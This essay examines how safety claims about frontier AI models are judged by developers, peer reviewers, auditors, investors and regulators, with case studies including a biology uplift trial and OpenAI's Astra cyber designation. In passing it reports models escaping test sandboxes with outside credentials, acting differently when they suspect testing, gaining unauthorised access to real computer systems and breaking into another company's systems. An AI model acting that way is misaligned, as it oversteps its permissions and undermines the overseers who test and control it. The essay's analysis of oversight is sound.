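# How Claims About Frontier AI Safety Are Judged: Peer Review, Company Disclosure, the Press, Investors and Policy

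## What a safety claim is and what it means to settle one

A safety claim is a published statement that a frontier AI system is safe enough, below a danger threshold, adequately safeguarded or compliant with a stated policy. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, together with the companies that build them, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These companies regularly publish statements about the dangers of their own models, for example that a new model cannot replace the experts needed to develop a novel weapon, or that its safeguards are strong enough for public release.

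Governments, customers and investors rely on safety claims, but few can check them. The companies that build the models still do much of the testing internally, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. Peer reviewers, outside evaluators, journalists, securities lawyers, legislators and judges then accept, dispute or overturn what the companies publish. A channel is an institution or practice through which people publish and judge safety claims. Adjudication is the process by which a disputed claim gets a verdict that others act on, with or without a court.

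### Descriptive and normative claims

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) argue in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* that the leading machine-learning conference should require reproducible evidence for safety claims, which they define precisely enough for reviewers to apply the definition. A claim must concern the safety, controllability or risk mitigation of a highly capable general-purpose model, and must be likely to inform governance, standards or procurement. A model counts as highly capable if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations (the European Union's threshold for systemic risk) or 10^26 (California's). A smaller model also counts if the paper reports any test for certain dangerous abilities, such as help with biological weapons or autonomous hacking.

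Their definition distinguishes descriptive claims from normative ones. "The model scores X on this test" is descriptive, while "The model is safe enough to release" is normative because it includes a judgement about how much danger is acceptable. Vishwarupe and colleagues count a claim as normative if the paper's abstract, conclusion or policy discussion uses it to argue about whether to release a model, whether a threshold has been crossed or whether a safeguard is adequate. The claim that a model refuses 94% of harmful prompts therefore becomes normative when it is used as a reason to release the model.

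Anthropic made both descriptive and normative claims when it released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the company tested the model in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, and most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping it. The model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. These claims are descriptive. Anthropic also made a normative claim when it assessed the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low.

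Getting from 3.1% to "low" requires assuming that the scenarios resemble real use and that the model behaves the same way when it does not suspect a test. Mythos 5.2 and the related Fable 5.2 expressed this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model, which Anthropic concedes makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict. Anthropic also based its verdict on training-time monitoring, transcript reviews and external testing. Testing cannot settle whether 3.1% is small enough, because that depends on how much harm an escape would do.

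In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) recommends two questions from her training as a biochemist: what did the experiment measure, and what claims does that support? A test can validly show that a model spots errors planted in a published laboratory protocol without supporting the broader claim that the model can help someone rescue a failed experiment. In *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), Anthropic similarly acknowledges that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model scored better on a set of tests that someone built.

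### Five types of claim

Most disputed safety claims belong to one of five types. The examples all come from Anthropic, which publishes a lot of this material.

- The model is below a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the developer's policy requires stronger safeguards or a halt. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the company credits the model with "CB-1" but not "CB-2" capabilities. CB-1 means that a model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. CB-2 means that it could replace the rare experts whom a novel weapon would need.
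- The safeguards are adequate. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, and in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) the company gives Fable's cybersecurity and biology safeguards as the reason it can offer that version to everyone. Help Net Security adds that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, while the company called the safeguards equally robust. Customers will notice the missing blocks. They have no easy way to check the robustness.
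- The remaining risk is low. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the company put the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) at "low".
- The company followed its policy. In the Opus 5.5 card Anthropic states that it tested the model's overall risk in the areas its own policies outline.
- The company understands an incident. During security tests in 2026, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. In Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) the company put this down to a failure of operational security, along with motivated reasoning by the models and their willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

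Vishwarupe and colleagues' list of categories covers thresholds, safeguards and residual risk. It omits policy compliance and explanations of incidents, which matter for the same decisions and can cast doubt on claims in the other categories. Anthropic published its explanation of the incidents on 31 August 2026, while its in-depth analysis was under way and an independent review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, was still being planned. The next day's system card changed the misalignment verdict from "very low" to "low", and Anthropic attributed the change to uncertainty raised by the incidents.

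### The documents

A safety framework is a developer's own policy that sets danger thresholds and the safeguards each one triggers. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI calls its own the Preparedness Framework. Twelve leading companies published or updated one in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report*, as cited by Vishwarupe and colleagues.

Other documents apply the framework's rules. A system card comes out with a model and reports its tests and the release decision. A risk report periodically assesses the risk from all of a developer's models, often with a fuller private version for selected reviewers. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months (*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, 2026). The August 2026 edition, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), bases its case on misalignment on eight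 numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (claim 1) and that the company's own threat modelling is sufficient (claim 7). The numbering makes it easier for a critic to dispute one claim without rejecting the whole case. The report also lists changes to two of the thresholds, for automated AI research and for novel weapons, so the developer that gives the verdict can also change the thresholds that determine it.

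Researchers inside and outside the companies publish preprints, which are papers posted publicly before, or without, peer review. A company that sells shares to the public must also make securities filings, which disclose information to investors. These include risk factors, passages that warn of what could harm the company. The legal test for what belongs there is materiality, meaning whether a reasonable investor would consider the fact important. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, according to Exame's *Do fim do mundo ao próximo Claude* (2026), so statements that it once addressed mainly to researchers and governments now also reach shareholders.

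### Settling a claim

Five questions bring out how any channel adjudicates:

1. Who decides?
2. What evidence do they see?
3. By what standard of proof do they judge it?
4. What follows from the verdict?
5. How does anyone correct an error?

A dispute from November 2026 shows why it helps to distinguish them. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research. In the Opus 5.5 card, the company reported that its internal measures did not show that AI had caused a sustained doubling in the pace of development. Anthropic later decided that Mythos 5.2 did not trigger the threshold either, and the blogger thezvi objected in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. METR had just estimated that AI was accelerating research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, potentially up to 3. That estimate was for a different internal model, but thezvi considers it reasonably close in ability.

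Anthropic based its decision on internal evidence. METR saw part of that evidence, and thezvi saw only what the other two had published. An estimate of 1.9 that could be as high as 3 is not enough for Anthropic to show that the acceleration is below 2, or for a critic to show that it is above 2. The threshold does not specify which of them has to prove their case. On biology, thezvi agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but complained that nobody outside the company could tell what higher number would have changed it. A blogger who wants a correction can publish an objection and wait for the next system card.

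Nobody can conclusively settle disputes like this one, partly because the developer holds the evidence and has good reason to keep some of it private. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that parts of its safety information would help malicious actors or are commercially sensitive. Outsiders therefore usually need the developer's consent to see the evidence. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found that developers typically grant non-public access through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the resulting assessments. Anthropic began giving a METR team employee-like access in October 2026, and METR will publish its results. This should narrow the gap between what developers and outsiders can see, but it won't close it. Brundage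 and colleagues rank audits on four levels of assurance, and an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level. They judged in January 2026 that the top two levels were not yet feasible.

The channels also address different questions. A peer reviewer asks whether a paper's conclusion follows from its evidence, a securities regulator asks whether a company misled its investors, and a court asks whether someone broke the law. A company can succeed with one and fail with another without contradiction, and none of the three has the general job of deciding whether a model is safe enough. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for something closer to that on 30 November 2026. He called for the US government to have the power to intervene against, or halt, models judged too powerful for their developers to control, according to *Anthropic hoãn ra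 mắt mô hình AI mới* in the Vietnamese newspaper An ninh Thủ đô. His request suggests that no such general power existed yet.

### A worked example: novices in a biology laboratory

A safety claim can remain unsettled even when the evidence is public and the experiment is careful. A central question for biology thresholds is uplift, meaning how much more people can do with a language model than without one. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public randomised trial on this question.

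The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and assigned them at random to two groups. One group of 77 had the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. The main measure, which the researchers registered in advance, was whether participants completed a core sequence of tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

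Four of the 77 participants with models (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The test for a benefit from the models gave a P value of 0.759, so "no significant uplift" is an accurate report of the result. If the models made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to them about three times in four.

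It is also a weak finding, because so few people succeeded. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without language models and 40.4% with them. They calculated that, at the rates they actually saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They therefore pooled the data from all five tasks in a statistical model chosen after the fact. For a "typical" task of this kind, they estimated that access to language models multiplied success by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the true effect was above 1. (The upper end matches that of the main result, but the two intervals measure different things.) A post-hoc analysis deserves less trust than a pre-registered one, but this one uses far more of the data, and its interval includes a large uplift.

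What the trial has shown depends on who has to prove what. The twofold and threefold limits in the table are illustrations and do not come from the trial.

| Burden of proof | What the interval must look like | Result with 0.74 to 2.62 |
|---|---|---|
| A critic must show that models help | Wholly above 1 | Not shown |
| A developer must show that uplift is under twofold | Wholly below 2 | Not shown |
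| A developer must show that uplift is under threefold | Wholly below 3 | Shown, for a typical task and these models |

Under the first two rules, the side that carries the burden of proof loses. A developer who cites "no significant uplift" as grounds for release is assuming the first row's rule without saying so, and a critic who replies that the trial does not exclude a doubling is assuming the second row's. More participants would narrow the interval, but someone would still have to choose a rule, and lawmakers can write that choice into a statute.

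How to interpret the trial also depends on its models, which date from mid-2025. Participants began with models such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, and GPT-5 arrived only partway through. Hong and colleagues caution that their results may not be a suitable estimate of worst-case risk from frontier models. Some readers took the trial as proof that the real barrier is hands-on skill and that no chatbot can supply it. Others thought the models weren't good enough yet. Only the first reading would reassure people about later models.

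Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reexamined the participants' transcripts and notebooks to find out which reading was right for the DNA-assembly task. In the original coding, 56 people in the model group requested the correct materials and only 12 of them succeeded, which suggests that the others lacked hands-on skill. But many of the 56 had ordered both right and wrong DNA fragments, and then used the wrong ones. According to the notebooks, only 29 people had both the right fragments and the right method in their last attempt. Twelve successes out of 29 is 41%, compared with 21% out of 56. Nobody can know how the others would have done with good advice, so Rodriguez and colleagues treat 41% as an upper estimate. They also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the participants.

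That weakens the case that hands-on skill is the main barrier, and it suggests that repeating the trial with newer models could show more uplift. The reanalysis appeared on 6 November 2026, more than fourteen months after the last laboratory session. By then Anthropic had moved from Opus 4.1, the newest in the trial, to Opus 5.5.

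## How developers judge and publish their own safety claims

A developer has to decide whether to release a model long before anyone can finish and publish a trial like that one, so it is the first to judge its own model. Outside evaluators, journalists and regulators mostly react to that judgment. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each describe their process in a safety framework. The company works out how its models could cause a catastrophe, sets a capability threshold at which that becomes plausible, tests each model against the threshold and gives the results to senior people, who decide. The public usually sees the evidence in a system card on the day of release.

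### From threat model to system card

Anthropic has written down most of these steps, and its rules on novel biological weapons show how they fit together. The company starts from a threat model, a specific account of how an AI model could contribute to harm. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, describes a hypothetical team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs from top universities. The team wants to make a new chemical or biological weapon that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. Without AI, it would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists.

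The CB-2 threshold follows from this account. To cross it, a model must be able to stand in for the specialist at every step from designing the agent to spreading it. Anthropic's baseline for comparison is a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Without a fixed baseline, each new model might look like a small step beyond the last, and none would ever cross the threshold.

Anthropic has a lot of discretion over how it tests its models. Until October 2024, its policy relied on evaluations specified in advance. It then switched to an affirmative case that a model is far enough from the threshold, because fixed tests could miss new risks or turn out too strict. It also dropped some numerical rules, such as spending 1% of computing power on elicitation (drawing out a model's best performance) and keeping a sixfold buffer between a tested model and the threshold. These changes are sensible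 because tests in this field go out of date quickly. But thezvi's complaint that no outsider could tell what higher number would have changed the biology verdict is really about this discretion.

Anthropic's subject experts then draft an assessment, and other staff look for weak methods and missing evidence. The draft and the criticism go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether any development or release that depends on it can go ahead.

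Anthropic sets the rules for its own periodic risk reports. If it releases a model between reports that is "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed, it must publish a separate analysis, for instance in the system card. Anthropic decides which models meet that threshold. It may redact the public version of a report for legal reasons, to protect trade secrets or privacy, or to avoid spreading dangerous information, but since July it has had to disclose the existence of each redaction. At least 200 employees see the full text. They may be the company's best-placed critics, and they can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously.

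Crossing a threshold does not automatically stop a release. For novel weapons, Anthropic promises protections that are at least as strong as those it already uses against known weapons and that cover more kinds of request. It recommends that the industry as a whole meet a tougher standard by making a strong argument that even well-funded attackers could not reliably get around the safeguards or steal the model. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following its industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

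### Who decides and who can overrule

OpenAI separates advice from decisions more visibly than Anthropic does. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025), a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company recommends the type and level of safeguards. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group may recommend releasing a model, testing it further or strengthening its safeguards. The company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees these decisions.

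Outside reviewers worry that the executives who can reject the group's advice also run the business. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly assessment by a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, recommends that OpenAI remove its leadership's ability to override the group.

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer have similar power. They tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust about a decision after they have made it. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and can elect members of the board, eventually a majority. The board and the trust must first both approve the risk report, however, when the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, which is the argument that Anthropic's models add little danger because rivals' models already pose it. Requiring their approval here is sensible because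 a company in a race can nearly always find a rival to cite.

Since April 2026, the trust has also been able to request an outside review of a risk report, and it must approve the reviewers. Without such a request, Anthropic has to commission a full outside review only if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version is too heavily redacted for readers to judge its conclusions. Anthropic itself decides whether a model has crossed that threshold, so its own judgment helps determine whether an outside review is required.

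The Future of Life Institute credits Google DeepMind with extending its Frontier Safety Framework to manipulation, misalignment and models used only internally. But the institute could not tell which internal body can halt a release independently of the executives, and recommended that Google DeepMind establish clear decision-making authority, an executive risk officer and an independent audit. Outsiders can at least identify who must approve a release at Anthropic and OpenAI, and can ask those people to explain their decisions.

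### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI sets two levels of dangerous capability. A model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical level could open up new routes, so OpenAI must also have adequate safeguards during development, even if no release is planned.

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity if, without human intervention, it can find unknown flaws and build working exploits "of all severity levels" for many well-defended critical systems. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal.

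OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August 2026 that the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model still in development. OpenAI had reached that conclusion the night before, based on a few days of internal results and expert opinion. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not yet classified the model at that level. OpenAI nevertheless paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

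With "cannot rule out", OpenAI counted its doubt against the model, placing the burden of proof on whoever wanted to treat it as safe. In February, Anthropic had a similar doubt about a different threshold but did not count it against Claude Opus 4.6. It determined that the model had not crossed its threshold for AI research, while conceding that this possibility was becoming hard to rule out with confidence and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. Like OpenAI, Anthropic still took extra care, publishing a report on the risk of sabotage by the model as a precaution.

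OpenAI's precautions delayed training and increased computing costs. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, reports that the company paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. The company estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work. If an alarm suggests that a model has breached a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. Otherwise, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI was responding both to the threshold and to an incident in which another of its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

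On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) formally designated Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, the company's first model at that level. OpenAI would restrict the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Two days later, it released the model as GPT-6 Astra, first to organisations in an access programme called Daybreak, with paying ChatGPT customers and software developers to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

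OpenAI judged that Astra had crossed the threshold and that the safeguards were good enough to release it anyway. The first judgment is easier to believe because it took the company time and money. Even so, a statement that a model is dangerous can also imply that it is powerful. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) opens by calling Astra the most capable model the company has ever broadly deployed.

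The second verdict let the release go ahead, and outsiders have little to test it against. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, objects that nobody can tell what level of assurance against misuse would be enough at the High level. A Critical designation makes that question more pressing.

OpenAI has not said who made the August decision. In July, it had split up its preparedness team and made senior staff in other teams separately responsible for biological and cyber risks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*. The framework gives leadership the final say, but outsiders cannot confirm that the people advising them still had an overview of all the risks.

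The system card kept changing after the release. OpenAI (2026) logged an update on 22 September, after revising some of its alignment tests and adding Astra's results on the new versions. A week later it added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on the model. Anyone who quotes the card should therefore give the date of the copy they read.

### When the developer changes the standard

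OpenAI also announced a change to the standard while still applying it. In the August post on pacing, the company said it needed a broader approach than the current Preparedness Framework and would develop the framework further. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes this as a rewrite of OpenAI's main security document. The episode shows how much freedom a developer has to change its own standard, though nothing suggests that OpenAI lowered the bar for Astra, which it later placed above the threshold.

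Anthropic used that freedom in February 2026, when it changed its best-known promise. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of the company's policy promised to pause development and deployment if Anthropic could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Later versions made the promise more specific. Version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, allowed Anthropic to deploy a model if the model's capabilities were far enough below the thresholds, or if the next level of safeguards was in place and a further assessment had confirmed they were sufficient.

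Anthropic (2026) replaced this with version 3.0 on 24 February. Its main reason was a collective action problem, since catastrophic risk depends on what all developers do. If a careful company paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research or work for the public benefit. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It had also found its lists of required controls too rigid for capabilities that did not exist yet.

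The company kept some promises that depend on what its competitors do, and the first three rows of this table summarise them. The last row shows what those three leave out and is not a scenario in the policy.

| Situation | Has Anthropic promised to delay? |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, with clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Yes, until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
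| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument | Yes, until it matches their overall level of protection |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Not necessarily, though it promises a significant effort to match it |
| The race is close and at least one competitor lacks strong safeguards | No |

"Highly capable" means the model has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. A model that crossed only the threshold for novel weapons would not trigger either of the first two promises.

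The close race in the last row is also where the old pledge would have required the greatest sacrifice, and so where it would have mattered. Anthropic's defenders can reply that a pledge nobody expects a company to keep under pressure has little value, and that admitting this is more honest. They can also point to version 3.1, which makes explicit that the company remains free to pause in any circumstances and would strongly consider it. But a company is free to pause without a policy. Outsiders could have caught Anthropic breaking the old pledge, but would find it much harder to catch it breaking the new ones, because Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario it is in.

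The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally, and its reviewers complained of a "moving goalpost". OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. If each company may relax its safeguards because another has, the least careful company ends up setting the standard for everyone. Anthropic gives this danger as its reason for dropping the pledge, though its critics can also use it to argue for keeping the pledge.

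Smaller revisions can matter just as much. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, and two of them reworded the AI research threshold, which concerns a doubling in the pace of AI progress. Readers could take this to mean that researchers become twice as productive or that AI capabilities advance twice as fast. In April the company specified the second meaning and gave an example. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, the combined gain is 3 × 3 = 9. At double the pace, one year would bring two years' gains, or 9 × 9 = 81. The second meaning usually sets a higher bar, since doubling researchers' productivity need not double the rate of progress.

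In July Anthropic added that a model does not cross the threshold if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if AI has made that progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be. The company says it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, which is different from a steady trend. This is a reasonable reading of the original aim, but it also makes the threshold harder to cross, so the duty to commission an outside review and the promises to delay are less likely to take effect.

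Some of the revisions tighten the policy, such as the trust's new powers and the duty to disclose redactions, which came in the same months. Anthropic also publishes a log of its changes with reasons, and has reported its own lapses. In October 2024 it admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late, that some tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, and that in one area it had not designed the tests to establish the required sixfold buffer. It judged the risk from these lapses to be minimal. Its new policy then doubled the interval between tests to six months and dropped the buffer rule. Both changes may have been improvements, but a company's compliance record tends to look better when the company can remove requirements it has missed.

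Under the current policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer judge the models and also propose changes to the standard for judging them. The board approves the changes after consulting the trust.

### How much outsiders can check

Anyone who doubts a developer's claim has to start from what the company has published. In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury audited 61 claims about the performance, safety and reliability of models, taken from 16 public documents by 12 developers. Chaudhury scored each claim on six points and asked whether a reader could validate it using only the information released with it. Only 21% of the claims, about 13 of the 61, were directly verifiable.

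The other 79% of claims may still be true. A developer may have excellent internal evidence for a claim and fail the audit because it left out a detail of the test. The audit is also a small proof of concept that covers more than safety claims, so 21% is not a reliable estimate for safety claims in general. The reasons for failure are more informative than the percentage. The main ones were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test procedure and no access to the setting in which the developer ran the test. A need for secrecy might excuse the lack of access, and sometimes the incomplete descriptions, but it does not excuse ambiguous wording.

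The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, from a Stanford-led team of academics, measures how much developers disclose about their models and the methods used to build them. Companies scored 40 out of 100 on average. A low score shows that outsiders lack information, not that a model is dangerous, and a company could disclose a great deal about a model it should never have released.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI scored the promises companies made in twelve safety frameworks. They used 65 weighted criteria, most of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They published a score, supporting quotations and their reasoning for each of the 780 combinations of framework and criterion, so a company that disagrees can identify the exact scores it disputes. Anthropic scored highest at 34%,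 Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

The criteria behind these scores come from industries that have had decades to learn from accidents, and Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They therefore also calculated what a company would score if it matched the best of the twelve on every criterion. It would score 51%, almost three times the median.

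The gap between what the best existing practices would earn and the median score was widest in governance (75% against 20%) and narrowest in risk analysis (28% against 17%). This suggests that nobody in the industry analyses these risks well yet, perhaps because the methods do not exist, and that most companies had not committed to governance measures they know how to adopt, such as appointing a risk officer or setting up an internal audit. Only Anthropic had documented anything like an executive risk officer, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

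The scores cover written commitments, and Stelling and colleagues warn that these may not reflect what companies do. They also scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. A company might behave carefully under a vague framework or ignore a detailed one. A low score does show that an outsider could not use the document to predict the company's decisions or prove that it had broken a promise. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. The study dates from 2025, so Anthropic's 34% is for the policy it had before the rewrite.

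The Summer 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's index assesses more than companies' written promises. Seven experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to whistleblowing. They used public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and a survey that five of the companies answered. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral each received an F.

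A grade like this is an informed opinion about a company's overall conduct. The reviewers chose their own weights, and the institute publishes only the average of their grades, so readers cannot see how much the reviewers disagreed. The overall grade also covers military contracts and positions on regulation, which may reflect a company's character but are little help in judging whether a given model is below a threshold. Reviewers can give little credit to a company that publishes little, so an F can reflect a lack of disclosure as well as bad practice. The evidence ends two months before OpenAI's announcement about Astra.

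### Why the developer still judges first

Only the developer can test a model before training is finished, test it without its safeguards, and inspect its internal activity. OpenAI's new monitoring system inspects that activity for every token (a small unit of text) that a model produces. The developer also employs many of the people who understand the model best.

A developer can also act quickly. After a few days of test results, OpenAI imposed new restrictions and made a public announcement overnight. A regulator or peer reviewer would have struggled to act that fast. For a Critical model the delay would matter because the danger begins during development, so someone inside the company has to decide on restrictions, whatever happens later.

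Secrecy is a weaker argument against outside review. Some details, such as how to get past a particular safeguard, would help an attacker. But Anthropic plans to show outside reviewers its risk reports with almost no redactions and to let them publish their criticism, provided they leave out confidential information. If that works, developers can get outside review without exposing dangerous details, as long as they choose reviewers carefully.

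The developer, however, has an interest in the answer, because it earns money from releasing models and falls behind if it waits. It also sets the threshold, picks the tests, decides whether the result is good enough and can revise the rules afterwards. Each of these steps involves judgement, and commercial pressure always pushes towards release, so the verdict can be wrong even if everyone is honest. A verdict that a model has crossed a threshold therefore deserves more trust than a verdict that it has not, which is what most safety claims report.

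Anthropic says in its policy that the best solution is probably for third parties to oversee all the relevant developers and determine which safety arguments are adequate. Until then, Anthropic judges its own arguments, but it has committed to commissioning an outside review of its compliance about once a year. The review will cover whether the company followed its procedures, not whether its decisions were right.

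## Peer review and the claims that bypass it

Scientists usually submit their findings to peer review, in which other experts read a paper and advise a conference or journal on whether to publish it. Developers publish system cards and risk reports directly, without this review, and most outside readers get their first chance to object after the model is on sale.

### What reviewers can check

Machine-learning researchers publish mainly at annual conferences such as NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. They submit a paper by a fixed deadline, usually without their names on it. Several volunteer reviewers, many of whom have also submitted papers that round, score it for soundness, originality and importance. The authors reply, the reviewers may change their scores, and a more senior researcher recommends a decision. A journal has no annual deadline, and its editor can ask for several rounds of revision.

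Reviewers see the paper, its appendices and sometimes the code. They seldom rerun the experiments, because they have several papers to read in a few weeks. With a frontier model they often couldn't anyway, because they would need the exact version of the model, perhaps with its safeguards off, as well as the prompts and the scoring rules. If a paper only summarises a test for dangerous abilities, a reviewer can check whether the conclusion follows from the summary but has to take the summary on trust.

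Acceptance therefore means that a few experts found a paper sound and interesting enough to publish, not that anyone has reproduced the results, let alone that a model is safe. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Position* that machine-learning conferences have accepted, and sometimes highlighted, misleading, flawed and perhaps even fraudulent studies. The workload makes careful review harder. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a survey of accepted papers at ten venues, shows the number at NeurIPS rising from 1,898 in 2020 to 5,286 in 2025, and the number at ICLR from 687 to 3,703. The conferences also needed reviewers for all the papers they rejected.

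### Models change faster than reviewers can read

NeurIPS closed its 2025 submissions in May, announced its decisions in September and met in December. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and replaced it with Mythos 5.2 in November. A paper on Mythos 5.1 submitted the day the model came out, to a conference that took as long as NeurIPS to decide, would not have received a decision until about January 2027. OpenAI released Astra only 27 days after its August warning about the model's cyber capabilities.

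Journals can take longer. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025), a preprint posted in May 2025, covers research that AI companies and universities had published up to that March. The journal *IEEE Access* published the peer-reviewed version, *Real-world gaps in AI governance research* (2026), when the data were at least nine months old. That delay is tolerable for a history of research, but a company can't wait that long to decide whether to release a model.

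Peer review can take months or years, so many AI companies publish blog posts and technical reports instead, according to Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face in 许 (2026), *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文*, a Chinese news report. Companies also have commercial reasons. Nur Ahmed, an AI researcher at the University of Arkansas, says in the same report that AI companies often gain little by disclosing technical advances, while drug companies can protect published findings with patents.

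People who try to influence AI regulation also often cite research that hasn't been peer reviewed. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) examines the research articles that companies, academics and others cited in public comments on AI rules. Preprints accounted for 1,867 of the 4,451 citations (41.9%), and that share did not clearly differ by type of commenter. Of the 921 distinct preprints, 401 had later passed peer review. Some of the other 56% had probably not finished review, so that figure is not a failure rate. But regulators had to weigh many of these papers before any reviewer had approved them.

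### What frontier companies publish

Nobody has a good figure for how much of the frontier companies' safety research passes peer review. The closest large study, by a team led by the Stanford metascientist John Ioannidis, covers 317 private AI companies worth more than $1 billion each. According to Herald Business' *Over half of AI unicorns have published zero research papers*, 166 of them (52.4%) had never led a research paper. At OpenAI, which employs about 4,500 people, only eight researchers had written five or more papers that met the study's criteria.

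许 reports in a preprint that the companies studied led 2,077 publications, of which 1,389 (about two-thirds) were peer-reviewed and 688 were preprints. Applying this figure to safety claims would be a mistake, because the study covers every kind of AI research and leaves out the blog posts and technical reports in which companies announce their models. It also leaves out Google DeepMind, which belongs to a listed company.

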